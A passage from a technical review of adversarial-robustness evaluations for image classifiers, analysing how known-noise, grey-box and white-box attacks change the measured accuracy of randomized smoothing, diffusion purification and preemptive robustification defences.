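*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar drop for much simpler defences, on web-shop pages that an AI agent reads as images. With Gaussian noise added to the page, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who ignored the defence and 12.1% against one who knew about the noise and averaged over two draws per step. The second figure is the worst case over three perturbations, including the one from the first attack, so it could not have been higher than the first. With JPEG compression, which involves no randomness, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% in the same test. An attacker who knows the transformation can therefore cause a drop this large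 even when there is no noise to average over.

It isn't always clear which attacker a paper has tested. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo et al., 2026) smooths models that use a vehicle's recent path to predict where it will go. The defence averages the predictions from 20 noisy copies of the recorded path. An adversarial driver changes the path slightly, using PGD to maximise the average distance between predicted and true positions.

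On a dataset of German roundabouts, an attack with a limit of 0.25 metres raised one model's error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing cut the error under attack to 1.41 metres, or to 0.49 metres in a version that also used noise in training. The attack seems to target the base model, because Schumann and colleagues describe its loss as the error "of the prediction model" and don't say that its gradients pass through the average over noisy paths, or give a number of noise draws for the attack.

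If so, the results show how well smoothing resists perturbations made for an unsmoothed model. A driver who knew about the smoothing might do more damage. This would be easy to test because the smoothed prediction is an average and already has a gradient. The attacker would maximise the error of the averaged path rather than the average error of the 20 separate paths, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the defender averages the paths.

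### When knowledge and step count change together

*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network, the selector, to choose a noise level for each image. An attacker might perturb the image to push the selector towards a noise level at which the base classifier does badly. To protect the selector, the method runs it on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median of its outputs. If that noise has standard deviation σ_m, a perturbation of ℓ2 length σ_m can't move the median outside the 16th to 84th percentiles of the selector's outputs on noisy copies of the unperturbed image.

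The CIFAR-10 experiments used two attacks. The weaker one ran PGD for 200 steps on the base classifier and ignored the smoothing and the selector. The stronger one also used the smoothing noise level, the selector and its settings, and ran for 500 steps in the main comparison with ordinary smoothing. The method with an unprotected selector did well under the weaker attack, but its accuracy dropped sharply under the stronger one. The version with the median lost less accuracy and still did better than smoothing with a fixed noise level.

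The difference between the two attacks can't be attributed to knowledge of the noise, because the stronger attacker also had more steps and could attack the selector. More steps alone can make a large difference, as they did against the random image transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues studied.

Two more runs would help separate the effects, one with 500 steps on the base classifier and one with 200 steps and the noise level and selector known. Equal step counts still wouldn't make the comparison entirely fair, because an attack with noisy gradients may need many more steps than PGD on an ordinary network. Running each attack until accuracy stops falling and comparing the final values is better. The comparison between the protected and unprotected selectors doesn't have this problem if both face the same attack.

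### Known noise against diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds Gaussian noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images step by step. The first stage is the forward process and the second is the reverse process. The DDPM sampler also adds a little fresh noise at every reverse step, while the DDIM sampler's reverse process is deterministic. The defender usually purifies the image once and classifies the result, without a vote.

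In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether diffusion-based purification protects classifiers by removing the perturbation or through its randomness. They attacked the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images with 20 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and computed exact gradients through the whole purification process. The white-box attack averaged over ten noise draws per step. In the other conditions, the attacker received the exact noise the defender would use in the forward process, the reverse process or both. The results for DDPM, which had 85.94% accuracy without an attack, were as follows.

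| Noise the attacker knows | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27% | |
| Forward | 45.41% | −1.9 points |
| Reverse | 35.25% | −12.0 points |
| Forward and reverse | 16.80% | −30.5 points |

Knowing the forward noise made a difference of only 19 images. The two separate drops add up to about 14 points, less than half the drop when the attacker knows everything. Either source of noise alone can apparently change the purified image enough to spoil an attack, so the attacker has to know both.

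These results count against the usual explanation for diffusion purification, that the forward noise washes out the perturbation. Both samplers use the same kind of forward process, so if it provided most of the protection, an attacker who learns its noise should weaken both about equally. DDPM lost about 2 points, while DDIM, whose only noise is the forward noise, fell from 42.19% to 4.98%, a figure that Hoang and colleagues reprint.

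Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purification works mainly because randomness hides the most effective attack direction, and that it is poor at removing perturbations. The known-noise result supports the second claim well, since the attack left 16.80% accuracy, which means its perturbations survived purification on most images. The size of the randomness effect is less certain. With 200 steps and 20 draws, the white-box attack lowered DDPM's accuracy to 41.02%, so the 47.27% figure was at least 6 points too high.

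They also tried to rule out sampling error as the explanation. They restricted the defender to 128 sets of noise, all known to the attacker, and averaged the attack direction over all 128. Moving images in this direction raised the loss much less than moving them in the best direction for a single known set. They take this as evidence against a perturbation that works for all noise.

That claim goes beyond what the experiment shows. The attacker took one gradient step, scaled it to different lengths and measured the loss on 128 images. An average direction can work poorly even when a better common perturbation exists, as happened with PGD on the expected loss of randomized ensembles. The experiment does show that precise averaging alone isn't enough to make the white-box adversary as strong as the one that knows the noise.

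White-box accuracy can also hide large differences in how well a purifier works when the attacker knows the noise. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both diffusion models to remove adversarial perturbations as well as noise, and white-box accuracy rose by about 4 points for each. According to figures that Hoang and colleagues reprint, known-noise accuracy rose from 4.98% to 39.16% for DDIM but only from 16.8% to 17.09% for DDPM.

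### How close can the white-box adversary get?

Liu and Wei ran a similar test in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the same budget and the DDPM sampler. Accuracy was 71.9% when PGD used one noise draw per step, 59.3% when it averaged over 15 draws, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. On 200 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%, but those attacks used the BPDA shortcut instead of exact gradients.

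They divide measured robustness into a genuine part, which remains when the attacker knows the noise, and a remainder caused by randomness. For the averaged attack on CIFAR-10, the genuine part is 23.7 points and the remainder is 35.6 points. They attribute the remainder to gradient masking, in which the defence makes good attack directions hard to find but does not remove them.

However, some of the remainder may be real protection. If the defender draws fresh secret noise for every prediction, no attacker can compute the gradient for that noise in advance. Only the part that a better white-box attack would remove is an evaluation error.

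Liu and Wei's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much better a white-box attack could do. The perturbations that PGD found for the same image under different known noise had an average correlation of 0.082 with each other. If every pair of perturbations has correlation ρ, the direction that best fits them all has correlation √ρ with each, which is 0.29 here. Liu and Wei's averaged attack reached 0.17. Under this simple model, a better white-box attack could raise the correlation somewhat, but it would still be far below the known-noise adversary's, which is 1 by definition.

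The shortfall may be partly due to the length of the attack's path. Liu and Wei took 40 steps of one thirtieth of the budget, which can move a pixel by at most 1.33 times the budget. If noisy gradients push a pixel the right way in 60% of the steps, its net movement is only 0.27 times the budget. The known-noise adversary gets consistent gradients and can reach the edge of the ball. Liu and colleagues' steps add up to five times the budget, which may help explain why their averaged attack left 47% accuracy instead of 59%, although it used fewer steps and fewer draws.

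### Fixed seeds and smoothing

Lucas and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the robustness of randomized defences doesn't come from their randomness. Part of their evidence is the smoothing experiment in which the fixed-seed and random versions had the same accuracy under PGD with about five or more noisy copies. They also tested a defence that adds noise to an image and refines it with an energy-based model, which scores how realistic an image is. Its fixed-seed and random versions had nearly identical accuracy with one, two or five noisy copies.

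The smoothing result was surprising because fixed noise should in principle be easier to attack. Even within the certified radius, an attacker who knows the defender's 100 noise vectors can look for a point where those particular vectors give a misleading vote.

The noise-to-signal ratio r of a single gradient gives an idea of how large this advantage should be. Averaging n fixed copies gives a gradient made up of the true gradient of G and a leftover error that depends on the draws. The white-box adversary can exploit only the first part. The known-noise adversary can exploit both, and so lowers the defender's average true-label probability faster by a factor of about

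√(1 + r/n).

At r = 100, the factor is 10 for one copy, 4.6 for five, 1.4 for 100 and 1.05 for 1,000. Knowing the draws makes almost no difference once n is much larger than r, because the average over them is nearly the same function as G.

By this estimate, five copies should be enough only if r is well below 1. That is unlikely for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, since Salman and colleagues' attack kept getting stronger up to 128 draws per step. More likely, Lucas and colleagues' attack was too weak to benefit from knowing the noise. They used Cohen and colleagues' version of PGD, which was weak even with 1,000 draws. Knowing the noise might well help a stronger attack at five copies. At the vote counts used in practice, from 100 to 100,000, averaging should make the advantage of knowing the noise much smaller.

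### Whether the two results conflict

The disagreement is about diffusion purification. Lucas and colleagues also fixed the seed of DiffPure, the original version of this defence, and attacked it with the PGD variant from AutoAttack. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising. The three studies compare as follows on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Accuracy, noise unknown | Accuracy, noise known | Share kept |
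|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | 88% | 67% | 76% |
| Liu and colleagues | 47.27% | 16.80% | 36% |
| Liu and Wei | 59.3% | 23.7% | 40% |

The 88% is suspiciously high, since Liu and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy at 89.26% on unattacked images and 55.96% under their white-box attack. Lucas and colleagues give neither the budget nor the number of noise draws for their test, but their attack evidently barely lowered the random version's accuracy. Comparing the 88% with the 76% therefore means comparing a weak result with another that may also be weak.

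Their experiment with several seeds supports the same conclusion. When the defence alternated between two noise patterns, accuracy rose from 67% to 83%, and with three patterns it matched the original. Three patterns are few enough for an attacker to compute a gradient for each and average them. The full recovery suggests that the attack instead followed the gradient for one pattern at a time, which no longer worked when the defence switched to the next.

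The two teams may also have fixed different noise. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but the reverse process that Liu and colleagues analysed also adds noise. If resetting the seed fixed only the initial noise, the test corresponds to the forward-noise condition, in which DDPM also kept most of its accuracy.

For purification with a single draw, the later studies are more convincing. They used exact gradients on CIFAR-10 and held the forward and reverse noise fixed. Once the attacker knew the draws, most of the measured white-box accuracy disappeared, and the studies' separate implementations gave similar accuracies.

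The two sides agree on smoothing. Liu and colleagues point out that a purifier classifies one random result, while smoothing averages over many. They argue that averaging over noise can flatten the loss around an image, but noise alone doesn't. Lucas and colleagues make a similar point about smoothing. Keeping the noise secret matters very little when a prediction depends on thousands of draws, although it matters a great deal with only one.

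### Adding noise to defeat the attack

Some defences increase the randomness on purpose. *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise in both stages of diffusion purification, on the conjecture that this misleads white-box attacks. Liu and colleagues similarly added an extra random correction to DiffPure's reverse process. This raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 89.26% to 85.25%. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under attack fell by 1.6 points.

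The extra noise could have raised the ℓ∞ figure in two ways. It may have made the best perturbation differ more from one draw to the next, which protects a defender whose noise stays secret, at least until the attacker resubmits the same image often enough to exploit the Nag Factor. It may also have made ten draws per step too few, which would weaken the attack without improving the defence. An evaluator can separate these effects by increasing the number of draws against the noisier classifier until its accuracy stops falling.

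## Grey-box and white-box adversaries at the same perturbation budget

Moon and colleagues (AAAI 2022) proposed a defence in which the defender alters images before releasing them and keeps the originals secret. They tested it on smoothed classifiers with 20-step randomized PGD, and report accuracy against a grey-box and a white-box adversary with the same budget ε. The white-box adversary knows everything the grey-box adversary knows, and more. It lowers accuracy more than the grey-box adversary on CIFAR-10, but much less on ImageNet. Much of the explanation is that the adversaries' perturbations, though limited to the same size, start from different images.

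### Moving the image before the attack

In this setting, a user uploads a photograph to a web service that labels it automatically. A man in the middle, who controls the connection, intercepts the upload and changes it so that the service mislabels it. But the user has the image first, so software on the user's side can act as a defender and change it before the adversary does. The defender replaces the original x_o with a version x_r that looks the same but is harder to attack, and discards x_o. Moon and colleagues call this preemptive robustification. The defender's budget is δ, so ‖x_r − x_o‖ ≤ δ, and in all their experiments δ = ε.

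A good x_r is one with no misclassified images nearby. For a classifier c, the robust region is

R_ε(c) = { x : c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε) },

and the defender looks for a correctly labelled x_r inside it by solving

min over x_r in B(x_o, δ) of [ max over x′ in B(x_r, ε) of L(x′, c(x_o)) ].

The inner maximum is an ordinary attack on x_r. The outer minimum moves x_r to where that attack does the least harm. Since users rarely label their own photographs, the defender uses the classifier's prediction c(x_o) in place of the true label, and so tends to protect wrong predictions as strongly as correct ones.

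The algorithm makes 100 updates. Each update runs 20 steps of PGD from x_r, computes the gradient of the loss at the end point, moves x_r against that gradient and projects it back into the ball around x_o. For ℓ2 budgets, Moon and colleagues omit the second derivatives of the loss from this gradient because including them made the updates unstable on a CIFAR-10 image. For a smoothed classifier, the inner attack is randomized PGD on its soft version, with five noise draws per step.

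### What counts as a successful attack

The grey-box adversary knows the classifier completely but doesn't know that anyone has modified the image. It takes x_r for the original and searches the ball around it. The original x_o is preemptively robust against this adversary if some x_r within δ of it has the correct label and lies in R_ε(c). In a test, the adversary succeeds by finding a misclassified point a with

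‖a − x_r‖ ≤ ε.

The white-box adversary also knows the robustification algorithm and its settings. It realises that x_r is not the original, tries to work out where x_o was, and returns a point a. It succeeds only if the classifier gets a wrong and

‖a − x_o‖ ≤ ε.

If either condition fails, the image counts as correctly classified. This applies even to a misclassified image at a distance of 1.01ε from x_o.

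Attackers in robustness tests normally know the centre of the perturbation ball. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) measures the budget from the test input and lets the attacker know everything about the defence except the state of its random number generator. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) defines a threat model as a function from each input image to a set of valid changes, and rejects any example that falls outside that set. Moon and colleagues also reject invalid examples, but their white-box adversary must produce valid ones without seeing the image that determines validity.

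### The reconstruction attack

The adversary estimates x_o by running the defender's algorithm in reverse. It starts at x_r and makes 100 updates, each with its own 20-step PGD attack. Each update moves the image to raise the loss at the end of that attack, whereas the defender moved it to lower the loss. The image stays within δ of x_r throughout. The adversary then attacks the resulting estimate, x̂_o, in the usual way with a budget ε′.

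If the estimate of x_o were perfect, the attack could use ε′ = ε. With an imperfect estimate, a perturbation of that size may leave the ε-ball around the true x_o, so Moon and colleagues try ε′ values of 0.25ε, 0.5ε, 0.75ε and 1.0ε and report the lowest accuracy.

How well the reconstruction works depends on where the defender's robustification algorithm started. On an unsmoothed CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the adversary recovered the original well when the algorithm started from x_o itself. When it started from a random point in the ball around x_o, about 80% of the estimates lay near the ball's surface, and most of the final attack images lay outside the ball.

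Such an error leaves the adversary little room. If the estimate is a distance e from x_o and the attack moves at right angles to that error, the final image is √(e² + ε′²) from x_o. With e = 0.8ε, the adversary can use at most ε′ = 0.6ε and stay within the ball. With e = ε, even the smallest budget in the sweep moves the image to 1.03ε from x_o, just outside the ball.

A better adversary would stop at the first misclassified point it reached moving away from x̂_o, because moving further risks leaving the ball for no gain. Attacks that search for the closest adversarial example, such as the DDN attack that Salman and colleagues used, are suited to this. Four fixed budgets approximate this only coarsely, so the white-box accuracies are probably too high even under the rule used to compute them.

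### Results on smoothed classifiers

The smoothing tests used ℓ2 budgets, with σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.25 and ε = 3.0 on ImageNet. The ImageNet tests used a network released by Cohen and colleagues. Each attack took 20 steps of length ε/4, for a total path length of 5ε within a ball of diameter 2ε, and PGD-10 repeated the attack from ten starting points. Predictions were majority votes over 50 noisy copies of the input. Moon and colleagues specify 50 noise draws "for evaluation", which presumably also covers the attack's gradients.

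| Accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD-10 | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, no defence | 56.02% | 53.01% | 9.61% | 8.61% |
| Robustified, grey-box | 91.37% | 89.98% | 62.27% | 57.24% |
| Robustified, white-box | 82.06% | 80.71% | 68.05% | 67.72% |

Without an attack, the classifiers correctly labelled 92.35% of the robustified CIFAR-10 images and 70.05% of the robustified ImageNet images, almost the same as for the original images.

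Under PGD-10, accuracy is 9.3 points lower against the white-box adversary than against the grey-box adversary on CIFAR-10, but 10.5 points higher on ImageNet. If the same examples counted for both adversaries, a competent white-box adversary could never do worse than the grey-box one, because it could ignore its extra knowledge and run the grey-box attack.

### The geometry in one dimension

Suppose images are points on a line, with δ = ε = 1 and x_o at 0. The classifier is right between −1.2 and 0.6 and wrong elsewhere. That interval is 1.8 wide, so every point in it is within 0.9 of an edge, and an attack of length 1 can succeed from any x_r. The defender's best choice is the midpoint, −0.3. The brackets below show where a misclassified point counts as a success for each adversary.

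```
Position         -1.2              -0.3   0          0.6
Classifier  wrong |              correct              | wrong
Images                             x_r   x_o
Grey-box        [---------------------------------------]
White-box             [---------------------------------------]
```

The grey-box adversary can cross either edge. Suppose it crosses the left one and returns −1.25, which is misclassified and 0.95 from x_r. The evaluator records a success, although the point is 1.25 from the original.

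The white-box adversary must return a point between 0.6 and 1.0. It knows that x_r is at −0.3 but not which side of it x_o is on. If it guesses wrong and also ends at −1.25, the evaluator records a correct classification for the same point that earlier counted against the defence. An adversary who knew that x_o was at 0 would move right and return 0.65, which satisfies both rules.

The order reverses if the classifier is right over a wider interval, from −3 to 0.6. The defender can now move to −1, and the grey-box adversary fails because it can reach only points between −2 and 0, all of which are classified correctly. The white-box adversary can work out that the defender moved away from the edge at 0.6, and it can succeed by crossing that edge if it places x_o even roughly in the right spot. Which adversary looks stronger therefore depends on how often the defender finds a safe place for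 x_r and how well the white-box adversary can retrace the move.

With many dimensions, the two balls overlap less than the line suggests. Let the defender move the image a distance d, and let the grey-box adversary add a perturbation of length ε at an angle θ to that move. The result lies within ε of x_o only if

cos θ ≤ −d / (2ε).

When d = ε, a grey-box perturbation of size ε keeps the image within ε of the user's original photograph x_o only if it points within 60 degrees of the direction back to x_o. A perturbation at right angles to the defender's move puts the image 1.41ε from x_o, and one in the same direction as the move puts it 2ε away. Moon and colleagues don't report how many of their grey-box examples lie within ε of x_o.

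### Why the order flips on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, the defender nearly always found a safe place, and the grey-box adversary lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was six times as large, it lowered accuracy by 12.8 points.

The white-box adversary's success changed in the other direction. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the original images lowered accuracy by 39.1 points, so at least 39.1% of the images had an adversarial example within ε of x_o. The white-box adversary lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, about 30% as much. On ImageNet, attacks on the original images lowered accuracy by 61.3 points, and the white-box adversary lowered it by only 2.3, about 4% as much.

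Smoothing may have made the originals harder to recover. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network without smoothing, at the same ℓ2 budget, the corresponding share was 64%. The defender of the smoothed classifier uses only five noise draws per step, so its path is partly random, and no adversary can retrace the random part by averaging more draws. This explanation is a guess, because the networks and attacks also differ. Measuring the distance between x̂_o and x_o on the smoothed networks, for several numbers of draws, would test it.

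The effect of restarts fits the same account. Going from one run to ten lowered grey-box accuracy on ImageNet by 5.0 points but white-box accuracy by only 0.3. Extra runs find more misclassified points, and they also create more chances for a vote of 50 copies to be wrong by chance. But a point misclassified for either reason doesn't lower white-box accuracy if it lies outside the ball around x_o.

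### The extreme case under ℓ∞

Moon and colleagues also tested networks without smoothing. Some were trained with standard adversarial training, and others with a variant that first modifies each training image to lower its loss, then trains on attacks against the modified image. The following accuracies were measured under AutoAttack. Moon and colleagues don't report the variant's accuracy on original images.

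| Test | Training | No attack | Original images attacked | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Standard | 86.72% | 51.68% | 81.70% | 86.72% |
| | Variant | 88.54% | – | 82.88% | 88.54% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Standard | 56.24% | 27.52% | 47.14% | 56.24% |
| | Variant | 61.01% | – | 48.24% | 61.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Standard | 90.85% | 71.21% | 83.56% | 79.48% |
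| | Variant | 92.57% | – | 89.32% | 80.79% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 3.0 | Standard | 55.05% | 27.58% | 43.32% | 37.49% |
| | Variant | 61.60% | – | 43.60% | 47.54% |

Under ℓ∞, white-box accuracy equals accuracy without an attack on both datasets and both networks, to the last decimal. PGD gave the same result. Each test used 10,000 images, and the white-box adversary never succeeded. If this reflected robustness, knowing about the defence would make an adversary harmless, even though an adversary unaware of it lowers accuracy by 5 to 13 points.

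Moon and colleagues explain that these attacks failed to land inside the ball around x_o because a single pixel value that changes too much violates an ℓ∞ limit. All 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image must be within 8/255 of the original. If each independently had a 99.9% chance of this, the whole image would satisfy the limit less than 5% of the time. On ImageNet, with about 150,000 values, the chance would be practically zero. An ℓ2 limit leaves room for a few larger changes.

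The last row of the table has another reversal, which occurs with AutoAttack but not with PGD. With PGD, grey-box accuracy was 58.13% and white-box accuracy was 54.23%, the expected order. Switching to AutoAttack lowered grey-box accuracy by 14.5 points and white-box accuracy by only 6.7. A stronger attack finds more misclassified points, but it doesn't help the adversary locate x_o.

### An adversary who has the original

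If the adversary has x_o, it can run PGD in the ball around x_o, as in the test without a defence, and send the result to the service in place of the robustified image x_r. Robustification changes the image but not the classifier, so the classifier makes the same mistakes as before. Every adversarial example lies within ε of x_o by construction and passes the validity test. Apart from noise in the votes, accuracy falls back to the first row of the smoothing table, 53.01% on CIFAR-10 and 8.61% on ImageNet.

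The white-box figures are 27.7 and 59.1 points above these values. That whole gap depends on the adversary not recovering x_o, so white-box accuracy measures both the secrecy of the original and the classifier's robustness. Similarly, a single-draw randomized defence can lose most of its accuracy once the attacker knows the draw.

An adversary who has the original image might do even more damage to the networks trained with the variant. Moon and colleagues designed that training to let original images lie near the decision boundary, as long as the moved images lie far from it. This improves accuracy when there is no attack, but it may make the originals easier to attack than they would be on a network with standard adversarial training.

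The stated reason for hiding x_o is that the man in the middle doesn't have it. The user's device modifies the photograph before sending it and discards the original, so the adversary sees only x_r. This is a fair description for a new photograph that exists nowhere else, and in that case the white-box test is sensible. The reason is less convincing if the user has already posted the photograph elsewhere or got it from the web.

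The validity rule also favours the defender over the user. The ball around x_o is meant to keep the altered picture looking like the original, but once x_o is gone, neither the service nor its visitors can compare the two. A man in the middle who gets a photograph mislabelled at a distance of 1.2ε from x_o has succeeded, and few people would notice the extra 0.2ε. Reporting accuracy for several permitted distances from x_o, for example from ε to 2ε, would show how much of the white-box result depends on the cut-off.

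### Taking the lower of the two accuracies

Moon and colleagues claim gains in worst-case accuracy of 28 points on CIFAR-10 and 49 on ImageNet. Each gain is the difference between the undefended accuracy and the lower of the grey-box and white-box figures, which is the white-box one on CIFAR-10 (80.71%) and the grey-box one on ImageNet (57.24%). They don't present the higher white-box figure on ImageNet as their main result, so the reversal doesn't inflate their claim.

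An adversary who can use whichever attack works on each image could push accuracy below the lower of the two attacks' averages. If the two attacks never fooled the classifier on the same image, accuracy against this adversary would be 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 54.9% on ImageNet. The reported figures are therefore at most 2.4 points too high for this adversary, much less than the difference that knowing x_o would make.

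Robustification also raised certified accuracy from 55.58% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.68% to 27.89% on ImageNet, though these classifiers used more noise than those in the attack tests. A certificate computed at x_r rules out adversarial examples within ε of x_r, so it covers the grey-box adversary. To cover every point within ε of x_o, the certified radius would have to be at least δ + ε. The certified ball would then contain the ε-ball around x_o, so the original would have been robust without modification.

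An evaluator can make the two columns comparable with little extra work by keeping every misclassified image from both attacks and measuring its distance to x_r and to x_o. The evaluator can then compute one accuracy by counting all the images within ε of x_r and another by counting all those within ε of x_o. A run in which the attacker knows x_o gives the lower end of the accuracy range.

### How later preemptive defences score attacks

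Later work mostly measures the attacker's perturbation from the image the defence has already modified. In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Frosio and Kautz (2023) train a second network, the robustifier, to modify each image so that a robustness certificate holds around the result. The attacker knows both networks but can alter the image only after the robustifier has processed it. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ attack budget of 8/255 and a defence budget of 32/255, the robustifier raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 33.7% to 43.1% and certified accuracy from 32.9% to 42.6%, without changing the classifier.

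With those budgets, an adversarial example can lie 40/255 from the original. The balls around x_o and x_r don't touch if the robustifier changes any pixel value by more than 16/255, and Frosio and Kautz found that it often used the full 32/255. Under the white-box rule of Moon and colleagues, practically none of the examples near x_r would be valid. The certificate is sound but protects only the modified image. An attacker who has the original image would face the old classifier and its 33.7%.

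Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, also measure the budget from the defended image and note that an ℓ∞ attack may end up 2ε from the original. Their "white-box" attacker knows the target network but not the defence, which makes it the grey-box adversary of the earlier study. For an attacker who knows about the defence, they add a test called Preemptive Reversion. The attacker applies the defence a second time, assumes that it moves the image by about the same amount as the first time, and subtracts that movement:

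x̃ = x_r − ( Def(x_r) − x_r ).

If the defence moved an image from 0 to −1 on a line and would move it next to −2, the attacker can subtract that second step (−1) from the current position (−1) to get back to 0. To compute the step, the attacker needs the network that the defender used to modify the image.

Wang and colleagues tested this against three defences on CIFAR-10, including a version of Moon and colleagues' algorithm shortened from 100 updates to 2. They then used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Without any defence, accuracy under attack was 74.0%.

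| Defence | Accuracy before reversion | Accuracy after reversion |
|---|---|---|
| UnAdversarial, which only lowers the loss | 77.1% | 75.1% |
| Moon and colleagues, 2 updates | 80.5% | 73.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 86.3% | 76.2% |

The second row is close to a direct test of the known-original argument. Once the attacker had undone the modification, the defence no longer protected the images. Yet the reversed images were slightly further from the originals than the defended images were by one standard measure of structural similarity (0.956 against 0.966, where 1 means identical), though slightly closer by a second measure. An attacker apparently doesn't need an exact copy of x_o to remove the defence. Wang and colleagues check resemblance only through such averages and don't reject individual examples for being too far from the original. This probably explains why their attacker succeeds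 under ℓ∞ while the earlier white-box adversary never did.

Their defence stays 2.2 points above 74.0%, and they interpret this margin as robustness that survives the worst case. An attacker with the true original would remove those points too, because the target network is the same. They also argue that full reversion is unrealistic, since the attacker needs the defender's exact weights and settings, and attackers who had to train a substitute network failed to reverse the defence. This argument holds for a defender who trains a private network, but their experiments use a public one, and they acknowledge that attackers could exploit public networks.

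*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (Liang and Pun, 2026) replaces the optimisation with ordinary image sharpening. The method applies a small edge-detecting filter to each image and adds the result, multiplied by α, back to the image. This reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks transferred from other networks by 12.7% on average. Every attack starts from the sharpened image, and none tries to undo the sharpening.

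Undoing the sharpening should be easy. Assuming the usual filter, with 8 at the centre and −1 at the eight neighbours, sharpening at α = 0.25 multiplies each spatial frequency in the image by a factor between 1 and 4. An attacker who knows α can divide by the same factors, which doesn't amplify rounding errors. This would lose information only where sharpening had pushed a pixel past black or white. The attacker doesn't need to guess a random starting point or copy a private network. Under the white-box rule of Moon and colleagues, this adversary would have x_o almost exactly.

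## Diffusion purification: how measured robustness fell as attacks improved

DiffPure, the original diffusion purifier, kept about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in its first white-box test in 2022. By 2026, the measured accuracy of the same defence at the same budget had dropped to about 42%. Most of the drop came from better gradients and a better-suited optimiser. The first evaluators had checked whether they used enough noise draws, and in that setting they had.

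### Noise at every step, and a long chain of derivatives

DiffPure first shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

x₁₀₀ = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ξ.

With the usual settings for ℓ∞ attacks, α is about 0.90. Relative to the image, the added noise is about as strong as smoothing noise with σ = 0.17, between the two lowest levels that Cohen and colleagues tested. The purifier then takes 100 small steps back to a clean image, x₀, adding a little noise at each step.

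A smoothed copy x′ + ξ changes one-for-one with the image, so an attacker on Gaussian smoothing only has to differentiate the classifier. Against DiffPure, the attacker has to go back through the 100 steps as well. If Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of xₜ₋₁ with respect to xₜ, the chain rule gives

∇L(x₁₀₀) = J₁₀₀ᵀ · J₉₉ᵀ ⋯ J₁ᵀ · ∇L(x₀).

Each matrix depends on the image at that step, and therefore on all the noise drawn before then. One purification uses about 310,000 random numbers, compared with 3,072 for one smoothed copy. Standard backpropagation also stores the network's internal values for every step, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have.

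### Four tests of one defence

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure and reported its first test. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced both the attack's gradient and its optimiser. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed exact gradients. The teams used two classifiers behind the purifier, WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, so results are comparable only within a column.

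| Test | Attack | Steps × draws | Gradient | Images | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | 100 × 20 | Adjoint | 512 | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | 200 × 20 | Surrogate | 512 | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD | 200 × 20 | Exact | 512 | – | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD | 100 × 20 | Exact | 510 | 43.53% | – |

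With about 500 images, the 95% confidence interval is a little over ±4 points. The fall from 71% to the forties is far outside that range, but the smaller differences among the last three tests could come from the choice of images, unless the teams used the same ones.

### The first test and its checks

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which treats purification as a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the purified image. Since the attacker reconstructs the path instead of storing it, memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps. The method gives the full gradient in theory, but the reconstructed path can drift from the real one, and the derivatives are then computed at the wrong images.

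They ran AutoAttack in two versions and reported the lower accuracy. The random version combines two forms of PGD with different losses and averages over 20 draws. The standard version has four attacks and is meant for deterministic networks, but it was stronger in a few cases.

The team checked for signs of a weak attack. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack stopped falling at five draws. Under another attack, which moves pixels around instead of changing their values, accuracy stopped falling at 20, so the team used 20 everywhere. Making the solver's steps ten times finer barely changed the accuracy.

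They also tested the adjoint gradient on one-dimensional Gaussian data, where the exact gradient has a formula, and the error shrank as the solver's steps got finer. However, this test could not reveal the main danger, which is that a drifting path can make the gradient wrong in a real, nonlinear diffusion network. With Gaussian data, every purification step is a linear function of the image, so its derivative is the same everywhere and drift doesn't affect it.

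All of these checks held the adjoint gradient and AutoAttack fixed. They showed that more draws no longer helped that particular attack.

### Changing the gradient and the optimiser

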